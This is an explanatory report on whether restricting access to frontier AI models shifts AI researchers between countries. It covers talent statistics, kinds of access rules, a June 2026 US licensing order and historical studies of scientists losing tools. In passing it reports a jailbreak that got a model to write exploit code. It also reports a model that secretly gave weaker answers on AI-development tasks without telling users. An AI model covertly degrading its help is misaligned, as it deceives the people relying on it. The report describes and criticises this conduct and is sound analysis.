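# Does restricting access to frontier AI models move AI talent between countries?

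## What the question means and where AI researchers are

Governments and AI companies increasingly decide who may use the strongest AI models. An access restriction is any rule or company decision that lets some people use a model but not others, whether by country, nationality, employer or purpose. Some people argue that these restrictions also change where AI researchers live and work.

Suppose an Indian citizen at a university in Toronto tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and a new rule cuts off her access to the best model, either because she lives in Canada or because she holds an Indian passport. A former classmate, an American in Boston, keeps his access. She could move, or she could complain, switch to the next-best model and carry on with her work. Whether restrictions redistribute talent depends on how many people in her position move.

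For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two models from the American company Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Under US export law, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. An Indian-born engineer with a green card is therefore not a foreign person. The same law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so a restriction can apply to someone working in San Francisco.

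### Models as research tools

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The company that trained it usually keeps its parameters, the numbers that training produced, on machines it controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the company can refuse them. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the hardware can download the parameters and run them, and no company can later cut off their access. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known examples. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) that, typically, an American company releases a new frontier model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind.

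Researchers use models as tools to write and debug code, run experiments, search the literature or work through proofs. A slightly weaker model may do nearly as well for this work. Some researchers also study the models themselves, and a substitute often won't do for that. For example, they can't find out whether one model helps its users build weapons by testing a different one.

When a researcher loses access to a frontier model, her output falls by the difference between what she can produce with that model and what she can produce with the best substitute she can get. This difference is the access gap. In an invented example, she finishes 10 experiments a month with no model, 25 with the best open-weight model and 30 with the frontier model. A restriction reduces her output by 5 experiments a month, not 20, because she can still use the open-weight model. The gap widens when a new frontier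 model comes out and narrows when the open-weight models catch up.

### Four meanings of "redistribute"

In this report, AI talent means people who can train, study or evaluate advanced AI models, excluding the far larger number who only use them. A restriction could redistribute this talent in four ways, which would leave very different evidence.

The Toronto researcher might move to another country, which is what most people picture and what someone could in principle count. Or she might stay, but a student in Chennai who had planned to join her lab applies to Zurich instead. The student is a diverted newcomer, a person who would have entered one country but goes to another. A count of departures from Canada would not include diverted newcomers.

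A researcher can also change employer without crossing a border, for instance by leaving a university for a company that has the model. AI hiring was already becoming concentrated in fewer firms before there were models worth withholding. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs job changes from about 535 million employment records. The top tenth of hiring firms received 73% of AI workers' moves between firms in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. The study includes only moves between firms headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia), so it can't show moves from one of these markets to another.

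Finally, she might keep her job and stay where she is, but switch from studying frontier models to a topic she can research with an open-weight model. Migration statistics would not show this change, though it could matter as much for AI safety as a move abroad.

For all four, it helps to separate stated intentions, such as a researcher telling a survey that she would leave, from realised moves, such as a new employer or country on her record. People are much more likely to say they will leave than to leave.

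### Measuring concentration

The concentration index is a simple measure of whether moves gather researchers in fewer countries or scatter them, which is a separate question from how many people move. It is the sum of the squares of each country's share of researchers.

Suppose country A has 60% of the researchers, B has 30% and C has 10%. The index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If a tenth of all the researchers move from A to C, the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%, and the index falls to 0.38. If all of C's researchers move to A instead, it rises to 0.58. The index is 1 when everyone is in one country, and with three countries it cannot fall below one third. The index is also the chance that two researchers, each picked at random from the whole pool, work in the same country.

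The index does not show which country has which share. If A and B trade places, so that B has 60% and A has 30%, it is still 0.46, though a government in A would regard the change as a disaster. The United States and China have roughly traded places in this way.

### Where researchers trained and where they work

The longest-running count comes from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. It used having a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, as a proxy for being a top researcher, and the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) covered the 2019 conference, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2022 one. Ma and Yang have since extended the series to the 2025 conference for the Carnegie Endowment. They traced 10,280 of that year's 25,677 authors from first degree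 to current employer, using career histories that researchers enter themselves on the paper-submission site OpenReview. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 20% | 13% |
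| Work in the US | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in the US | 56% | 32% | 21% |

The 2022 shares are ranges because the published figures differ. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the US 42% and China 28%, while Ma and Yang give 46% and 27%. The 2019 workplace shares are based on where an institution has its headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's Beijing lab would count as working in the US.

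헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report on the Carnegie study, lists 10,280 authors in 2025, of whom 4,174 worked in China and 3,514 in the United States. The next largest groups were much smaller, with 706 in Europe outside the UK, 487 in South Korea, 312 in the UK and 271 in Singapore. The concentration index based on these counts is about 0.29.

The US and China account for nearly all of the concentration index, so their combined contribution is enough to show how it has changed. Using the shares to one decimal in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, that contribution fell from 0.289 in 2022 to 0.282 in 2025. Concentration barely changed, even though China took the lead from the US. Even the direction of this small change is uncertain, because Sheehan and Zhuang's shares for 2022 give a starting value of 0.255, which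 would make it a rise. The contribution was 0.36 in 2019, and the drop since then is large enough to appear with either set of 2022 shares, though the headquarters problem makes its exact size uncertain.

The table mostly reflects China adding researchers from among its own graduates, rather than researchers leaving America for China. Chinese-trained people working in China rose from about 26% of all authors in 2022 to 39% in 2025 (calculated by multiplying the table's rows), which accounts for almost all of China's gain. The conference also more than doubled in size, from 2,671 papers to 5,823. If the number of authors per paper held steady, the American share of 34% in 2025 represents about 60% more people than the 46% share in 2022. So the United States probably gained researchers even as its share fell, while China gained them faster. Few Chinese-origin researchers already in the United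 States seem to have gone back. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

Ma and Yang write that more Chinese graduates are staying in China, probably because jobs in its AI industry are easier to find and US visas are harder to get. They do not list access to models as a reason. The term "returning" also does not apply to a growing group of researchers. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which argues that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad.

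The Carnegie study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures are based on the country of each researcher's first degree and the country where they work now, so they include someone who left Beijing for Pittsburgh in 1998 as well as someone who left last year. This would make a sudden response to a new restriction hard to spot.

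### Figures that go wrong in retelling

Secondary accounts often confuse the share of all authors with the share of those who work in the US. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers work at US institutions. Both numbers match a web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is labelled version 3.0 of MacroPolo's work. The page is not a usable source because it puts the share of Chinese-trained researchers who stayed in China in 2019 at 16%, while MacroPolo's own figure was 34%, and it describes the same 4,622 people first as authors at one conference and then at three.

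Both percentages also appear elsewhere with other meanings, which may explain the mistake. KrASIA gives 38% as the share of top researchers *at US organisations* in 2022 who had graduated from Chinese universities. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives about 72% as the share of elite AI researchers whose first degree comes from outside the United States. The mistake matters for the question of access because a reader who believes that 72% of Chinese-trained researchers work in America will expect an American rule about passports to affect most of them, when the 2025 figure is 21%.

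### What the baseline leaves out

China's lead over the United States is larger under wider definitions of "AI researcher". 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites counts by the data company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China produced 35.9% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the US 12.0%. China's lead is much smaller among NeurIPS authors, at about six to five. The NeurIPS count is the closest to AI talent as defined above, but it also omits people whose employers don't let them publish, many of whom work at companies with frontier models.

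None of these counts records citizenship, either. *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, in data that runs to September 2022. An unknown share of that 70% are now citizens or permanent residents, whom a rule against foreign persons would not cover. The rule would therefore apply to a smaller number of researchers, and nobody has published that figure.

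### The argument in five premises

The claim that access restrictions redistribute AI talent, and AI safety work along with it, rests on five premises.

1. A restriction shuts out identifiable researchers. There have to be particular people who had the model, or would have had it, and now cannot get it by some other route.
2. The loss is large after substitutes. This is the access gap again: if an open-weight model does the job almost as well, there is little to react to.
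3. The people shut out respond by moving. In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29% of its top AI researchers if it cancelled the visas and immigration status of everyone of Chinese origin, but the calculation simply assumed that all of them would go back to China. With a cancelled visa that is a fair first guess. Someone who has lost only a model can stay where she is.
4. The moves have a net direction. If as many researchers leave a country as enter it, the map looks the same afterwards. The kind of rule matters here too. A rule about residence gives the Toronto researcher a reason to move to the favoured country, while a rule about her passport would follow her there.
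5. Safety-relevant capability follows the people. This means the people, model access and computing power needed to evaluate, understand and secure advanced AI models. A researcher who moves takes her skills with her, but not necessarily the other two.

The argument is no stronger than its weakest premise, and may well be weaker. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

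## Kinds of access restriction and whom each shuts out

The argument's first premise is that a restriction shuts out particular people who have no other way to get the model. Who they are depends on the criterion the restriction uses. Governments and AI companies have used five criteria so far, and what an excluded researcher would have to change to gain access is different for each.

| Kind of rule | Sorts people by | Real case | What would restore access |
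|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The country they are in | Anthropic's list of unsupported regions | Moving to a supported country |
| Nationality | Citizenship or immigration status | The US directive of June 2026 | US citizenship, a green card or protected status |
| Ownership | Who controls their firm | Anthropic's September 2025 rule on Chinese-controlled firms | New owners for the firm, or a job at another firm |
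| Employer | Whether their organisation has approval | Claude Mythos 5, for chosen partners | A job at an approved organisation |
| Purpose | What they want to do with the model | Claude Fable 5's limits on building language models | A different research topic |

A single rule can combine these kinds of restriction. The June 2026 directive restricted access by both nationality and location, and within two weeks access depended largely on a person's employer.

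### Place and ownership

By September 2025, firms based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). This restriction has received less attention than the June directive, but it permanently covers many more researchers. The Carnegie Endowment counted 41% of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference as working in China.

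In that count, the share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China kept rising between 2022 and 2025, which gives little sign that the rule pulls researchers towards supported countries. Jobs and visas also changed over those years, so the count doesn't isolate the rule's effect, but any pull from model access was too weak to outweigh those changes.

Companies can also get around rules based on location. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from restricted regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries they had incorporated in other countries. A firm could satisfy the rule on paper without moving any researchers abroad.

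Anthropic meant its ownership rule of 4 September 2025 to close that route. The rule covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. That includes firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also worried about distillation, which means training a rival model on an existing model's answers.

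Registering in another country therefore no longer gets a firm access; its owners have to change. Its staff can regain access much more easily, by changing jobs, because the rule applies to the company and not to them. A Dutch citizen who works in Singapore for a Chinese subsidiary loses Claude, but can get it back by moving to a Singaporean-owned company there, where Chinese citizens can use it too.

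### The 18 days in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in the Miami Herald, 2026).

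Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times published its account as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

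Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit code. The access gap was therefore about zero for the ability that prompted the order, though Fable 5 was well ahead of those models on other work.

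More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon signed an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether other models had the same capability, whether his department had tested them all against one standard, and what it would take to lift the order. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

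Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign staff, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

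The June episode is poor evidence about the effects of nationality rules, because the order never separated Americans from foreigners among Anthropic's customers. For the first two weeks, the American in Boston and the Indian citizen in Toronto had both lost Fable 5, and neither could have regained it by moving to the other's city. After 26 June, access to Mythos 5 depended on a list of approved organisations, so an Indian engineer on a temporary visa at an approved company could use it while an American professor could not.

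Anthropic is the only place where colleagues may have had different access because of their nationality, between 12 and 26 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered its foreign staff, but the company has not published how many people were affected or whether their American colleagues kept using the models.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction at the same time. The administration asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. The request involved no licence and did not mention nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes an unnamed developer that on 26 June limited its new models to a "small group of trusted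 partners" after sharing their participation with the government. The government thus applied a nationality rule to one company and an employer rule to another in the same month, over much the same concern.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export control bureau uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it.

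He relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other comes from a regulation on items that might end up with military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That regulation is an odd basis for a rule that also covered Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

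The department relied on the deemed export rule to restrict people inside the United States. Under this rule, a person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Shanghai who later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian, and a control aimed only at China would not affect her. The June letter applied to every country, so the distinction made no difference.

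Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's parameters, architecture or source code. In 2016 the department explained that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

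The department's best reply is probably that access to a model is nearly as good as a copy if someone can reproduce much of its ability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. But the same logic would apply to ordinary software. An engineer can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exempt compiled programs from the deemed export rule.

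These doubts are weaker for the employees at AI companies who work directly with a model's parameters, because giving someone the parameters probably is a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay concedes. A court could therefore strike down a nationality rule for the millions of people who send prompts but uphold it for the foreign engineers who build the models. Though a tiny share of users, these engineers are a large share of the AI talent whose movement is in question.

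### Foreign persons and the foreign-born

Much of the commentary on the June order treated it as a rule about immigrants. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would convince many "Chinese-born" researchers at American labs to return to China. The same article describes the order as covering Anthropic's "non-citizen employees". Both descriptions are too broad because they include naturalised citizens or green card holders, whom the order did not bar.

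Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 65 were born abroad. If 25 of these have become citizens, 20 have green cards and 20 are on temporary visas, the order bars only the 20 on temporary visas. A reader who takes "foreign-born" literally would expect it to bar all 65, more than three times as many. These numbers are invented because no lab has published the real ones, but the error is always an overestimate.

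In 2005 the Commerce Department proposed a rule closer to what the commentators described, which would have based deemed export restrictions on a person's country of birth rather than current citizenship. It dropped the idea after hundreds of comments, many from worried scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

A lasting nationality rule would still affect more people than those it names. Companies build models into their own software, so a foreign employee can use a restricted model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which of their foreign staff could reach the two models, directly or through internal tools. An employer that has to do this for every new model may find it simpler to give foreign staff other work.

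### Employer and purpose

Restrictions based on employer predate the June order. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical software. When it launched the June models, Anthropic planned to add more organisations over time, including a small number of life science researchers. To get access, an independent researcher has to join an organisation on the list or persuade Anthropic to add hers, since relocating doesn't make her eligible.

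Purpose rules let a person use the model, but only for some purposes. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag certain kinds of request. If someone asks about cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, and at first hid these limits from users. The model would still answer, but less well. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the passage on these limits from the system card, the technical document released with the model. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

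That figure is a share of all use of the model, and AI researchers are a tiny share of users, so the limits could affect a much larger share of their requests. If the affected organisations account for 1% of all traffic, the limits apply to about 3% of their requests, and if they account for 0.1%, up to 30%. Anthropic has not published these organisations' share of traffic.

Researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised the day after the launch. It kept the limits but made them visible, so flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 like the others.

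Now that researchers can see the restriction, they can weigh it when deciding whether to move. A researcher who didn't know about it had no reason to respond, and might just have concluded that Fable 5 was not very good at her kind of problem.

The rule also targets a narrower group than the outcry suggested. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives examples of the work it targets: systems for pretraining (the first and largest round of a model's training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic expects the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected. Its stated reason for the rule is that it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards.

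Someone who works on those things can get full help back by changing topic. If Howard is right about how Anthropic treats its own researchers, she can also get it back by taking a job there, and the purpose rule then works like an employer rule.

### What a move would gain

These rules affect the decision to move in different ways, as the invented numbers from earlier illustrate (30 experiments a month with the frontier model and 25 with the best open-weight one). The Indian citizen in Toronto, for example, is considering a move to Boston.

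| Rule in force | Output in Toronto | Output in Boston | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Place rule that excludes Canada | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Nationality rule that excludes Indians | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Employer rule, with approved organisations only in the US | 25 | 30 with an approved job, otherwise 25 | 5 or 0 |
| The same employer rule plus the nationality rule | 25 | 25 | 0 |

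A place rule rewards moving in. Her output rises by five experiments a month as soon as she arrives, whatever job she takes.

Under a nationality rule, she loses the same five experiments in both cities, so the rule alone gives her no new reason to prefer Toronto. If everyone could previously use the model over the internet, living in the United States never gave her better access to it. In that case, it isn't quite right to say, as people often assume, that such a rule drives foreigners out of the country.

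The effect is much stronger where an American job did bring better access. Suppose the researcher already works at a lab in San Francisco and produces 30 experiments a month with its unreleased model. A lab in another country, with a slightly weaker model, offers her a job where she could produce 28. Before the nationality rule, she would produce two fewer experiments a month by leaving. The rule cuts her output in San Francisco to 25, so she would then produce three more by leaving. A nationality rule therefore removes a reason to come to the US or stay mainly for people who work at the frontier labs or hope to.

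The exemption for green card holders works in the other direction, because it gives a researcher who expects her green card next year a reason to stay. It gives someone with many years to wait little reason to do so.

The June letter also contained a place rule, under which an American in Toronto would have lost access to the models and regained it by returning to the United States. The order could have drawn Americans home while making the United States less attractive to everyone else, if it had lasted and Anthropic had found a way to check nationality.

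### Four hard cases

A place rule does not restrict a Canadian in San Francisco, because she is in the United States. The June order barred her unless she had a green card or protected status, and going back to Canada would not have given her access. From 26 June she could use Mythos 5 if she worked for an approved organisation or for Anthropic, but she had to wait until July for Fable 5.

Anthropic's summary of the order mentions only foreign nationals, which would leave an American in London free to use the models. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for any destination worldwide, so its wording barred him for as long as he was outside the United States. His position is worse if he works for a British company, because the legal definition of a foreign person also includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. Nobody had to decide his case, because Anthropic had shut the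 models off for everyone.

Whether Anthropic's rule bars a Singapore start-up with Chinese owners depends on who the owners are. If a company headquartered in Shenzhen holds 60%, the rule bars the start-up. If two Chinese citizens living in Singapore hold the 60%, the majority test doesn't apply, because it refers to companies. Anthropic could still refuse access if it judged that the ownership structure put the start-up under Chinese control. It could do the same if a Shenzhen parent cut its stake to 49%.

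**An American professor who studies language models** isn't shut out by her location, her nationality or her university's ownership, but her research topic affects what she can do. If she tests models for dangerous behaviour, the limits on language-model development should rarely affect her. However, Opus 4.8 will often answer her questions about hacking or biology in place of Fable 5, which is a serious problem if she wants to measure Fable 5's abilities in those areas. If she designs training systems, she will run into the development limits all the time. She can't use Mythos 5 unless Anthropic admits her university. A job at Anthropic might solve all of these problems, but moving abroad wouldn't help with any of them.

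### Access rules in late 2026

The withdrawal of the June controls did not settle whether remote use of a model counts as an export, and Lutnick had reserved the right, in his letter of 26 June, to change the licence requirements again. A foreign researcher choosing between job offers in San Francisco and London has to allow for the chance that the controls return.

Most of the newer restrictions sort people by employer. In September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but give trusted testers the strongest hacking abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

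The strictest employer rule is to keep a model inside the company that built it. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to offer the model to outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

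The gap has since grown. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If Anthropic does this, a researcher in Chennai and a researcher near Anthropic's office will both have to work there to use its best model, unless the company picks them as outside testers.

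## What losing a research tool costs a scientist

The argument's second premise is that losing a frontier model hurts a researcher's work a lot, even after she switches to the best substitute. Nobody seems to have measured this for 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from scientists who lost laboratories, mice, colleagues or foreign journals, and from programmers who lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023.

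### Laboratory disasters

In January 2002 a fire destroyed equipment and material in two biology laboratories at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The university put the damage at $4 million, but the worst loss for one of the scientists was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) covers 102 fires, floods, explosions and similar events at research institutions between 1980 and 2012. For up to 20 years after each event, it tracks the publications of the scientists who ran the damaged laboratories, 244 in all.

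They matched each of these lab heads with a scientist in the same field at another institution who had a similar career and publication record. Before the disasters, the two groups published at about the same rate. Afterwards, the affected lab heads published 16% less, or about 0.6 fewer papers a year, and on average they never caught up. Their output fell most for highly cited papers, by about 28% for those in the most-cited 5%, compared with 14% for those in the less-cited half.

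Lab heads who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment and material showed no significant drop, and neither did colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories were undamaged. The harm therefore probably came from losing equipment and material, rather than from the distress or disruption the event caused.

The effect varied greatly with the kind of capital the scientists lost. Generic capital is equipment that a laboratory can buy again, while specialised capital is equipment or material that scientists build up themselves for one line of research. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's appendix reprints newspaper reports with an example of each. A 1993 fire at a medical centre in Dallas destroyed a $160,000 imaging machine, among other things, and officials expected the fire to set researchers back by at least two months. A 1985 fire at a US marine fisheries laboratory destroyed most of 25 years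 of data on ocean life, and one specialist lost 25,000 vials of fish eggs.

Lab heads who lost only generic capital published less for about two years and then recovered. Among those who lost specialised capital, output weighted by journal standing stayed about 24% lower. These lab heads also moved to new topics more often, judging by the keywords on their papers.

Although the disasters struck more or less at random, the kind of capital each laboratory owned wasn't randomly assigned. As the authors acknowledge, comparing generic and specialised losses therefore can't prove that specialisation caused the lasting damage. Laboratories that lost specialised capital also tended to suffer somewhat more damage in dollars.

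The study's one result on movement is that affected lab heads were more likely than their matches to stop publishing and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution. That doesn't look like scientists moving to get better equipment. However, moving could not have restored the strains from Santa Cruz, because they did not exist anywhere else, whereas a researcher who loses access to an AI model knows where people can still use it.

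### Bombed buildings and dismissed scientists

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared two shocks to universities: the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much, and the department later recovered. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much output normally varies.)

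This is consistent with the permanent losses Baruffaldi and Gaessler found among individual scientists after laboratory disasters, because Waldinger studied departments. A department can renovate or hire someone with a different project, even when one of its geneticists has lost 14 years' worth of strains and has to start again.

*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about Ukraine, where the loss of people seems to explain most of the fall in research output since the war began. For a country subject to an access restriction, whether researchers leave may therefore matter more than how much productivity the remaining ones lose.

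### The mouse fire of 1989

Losing access to an AI model is more like a fire at a supplier than a fire in the scientist's own laboratory. In May 1989 a fire destroyed the Jackson Laboratory's mouse production plant in Maine, which had been selling 40,000 mice a week to 11,200 laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crisis Over Shortage of Mice*. The fire killed 400,000 to 500,000 animals, depending on the account. But the laboratory still had its research colonies, according to The Scientist's *Jackson Fire Imperils Research*, so it could breed the same strains again. Similarly, an AI company that withdraws a model still has the parameters and can restore access.

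Two years later production was at 90% of its old level. The laboratory's director estimated that the shortage had slowed or halted $600 million to $700 million worth of American research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Years After Fire, Producer of Rare Research Mice Is Back* (1991). That figure is the budget of the affected projects rather than the value of the science the shortage prevented.

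Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler (2020), in *Fire and Mice*, used archival records to identify which scientists depended on which mouse strains. The affected scientists published fewer papers, but the drop was much smaller when adjusted for the papers' quality. Many started work unrelated to their earlier research.

American scientists' use of the scarce strains fell permanently, even though the shortage was temporary. If researchers respond to restrictions on AI models the same way, some who switch models during a restriction will not switch back when it ends, and the next restriction will disrupt their work less.

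### Scientists cut off after 1914

A frontier model is partly a machine and partly a store of knowledge, so the effects of losing access to knowledge also matter here. The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, international conferences stopped or admitted only one camp, and after the war Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies.

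*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall similarly. Scientists therefore probably cited fewer of the enemy's new papers because they hadn't seen them, rather than to snub the other side.

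To measure the effect, the study compared fields that had relied more or less on foreign research. American biochemists had relied heavily on German work, and 32% of their pre-war citations to frontier research were to work from what became the enemy camp. American biologists relied more on research from home. Both groups were in the same country during the war, but the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The overall results also held without chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons. Scientists in the affected fields did not die at unusual rates.

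Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much as those who relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more than the rest, in absolute terms. Someone who thinks the second-best model is never good enough could cite the first result, since it suggests that a small step down from the frontier can cause a large loss.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a scientific paper contains a particular finding. A biochemist who couldn't read the latest German paper on an enzyme could not get the same result from a good Scottish one, but two AI models of similar ability can usually fix the same bug. The analogy works better for research on a particular model, because no other model can replace the one being studied. The wartime split also lasted for years. Measured by the similarity of paper titles, research in the two camps did not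 return to its pre-war closeness until 1930.

### Which kind of capital a frontier model is

What a researcher builds around a frontier model is more specialised than the model itself. The model looks like generic capital, because she can sign up for a rival company's model in minutes and it will help with almost any topic.

Suppose the researcher in Toronto loses access to a Claude model she has used for a year. She keeps her prompts and the code that runs her experiments, though she'll have to adjust them for a new model. She also keeps her evaluation data, the set of questions she asks models, and can use it to test any model. But she can't add new results to the year of measurements she took on the old model. If she had a fine-tuned version, a copy that the company trained further on her data, she loses that too. She can train another model on the same data, which might take weeks but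 not 14 years.

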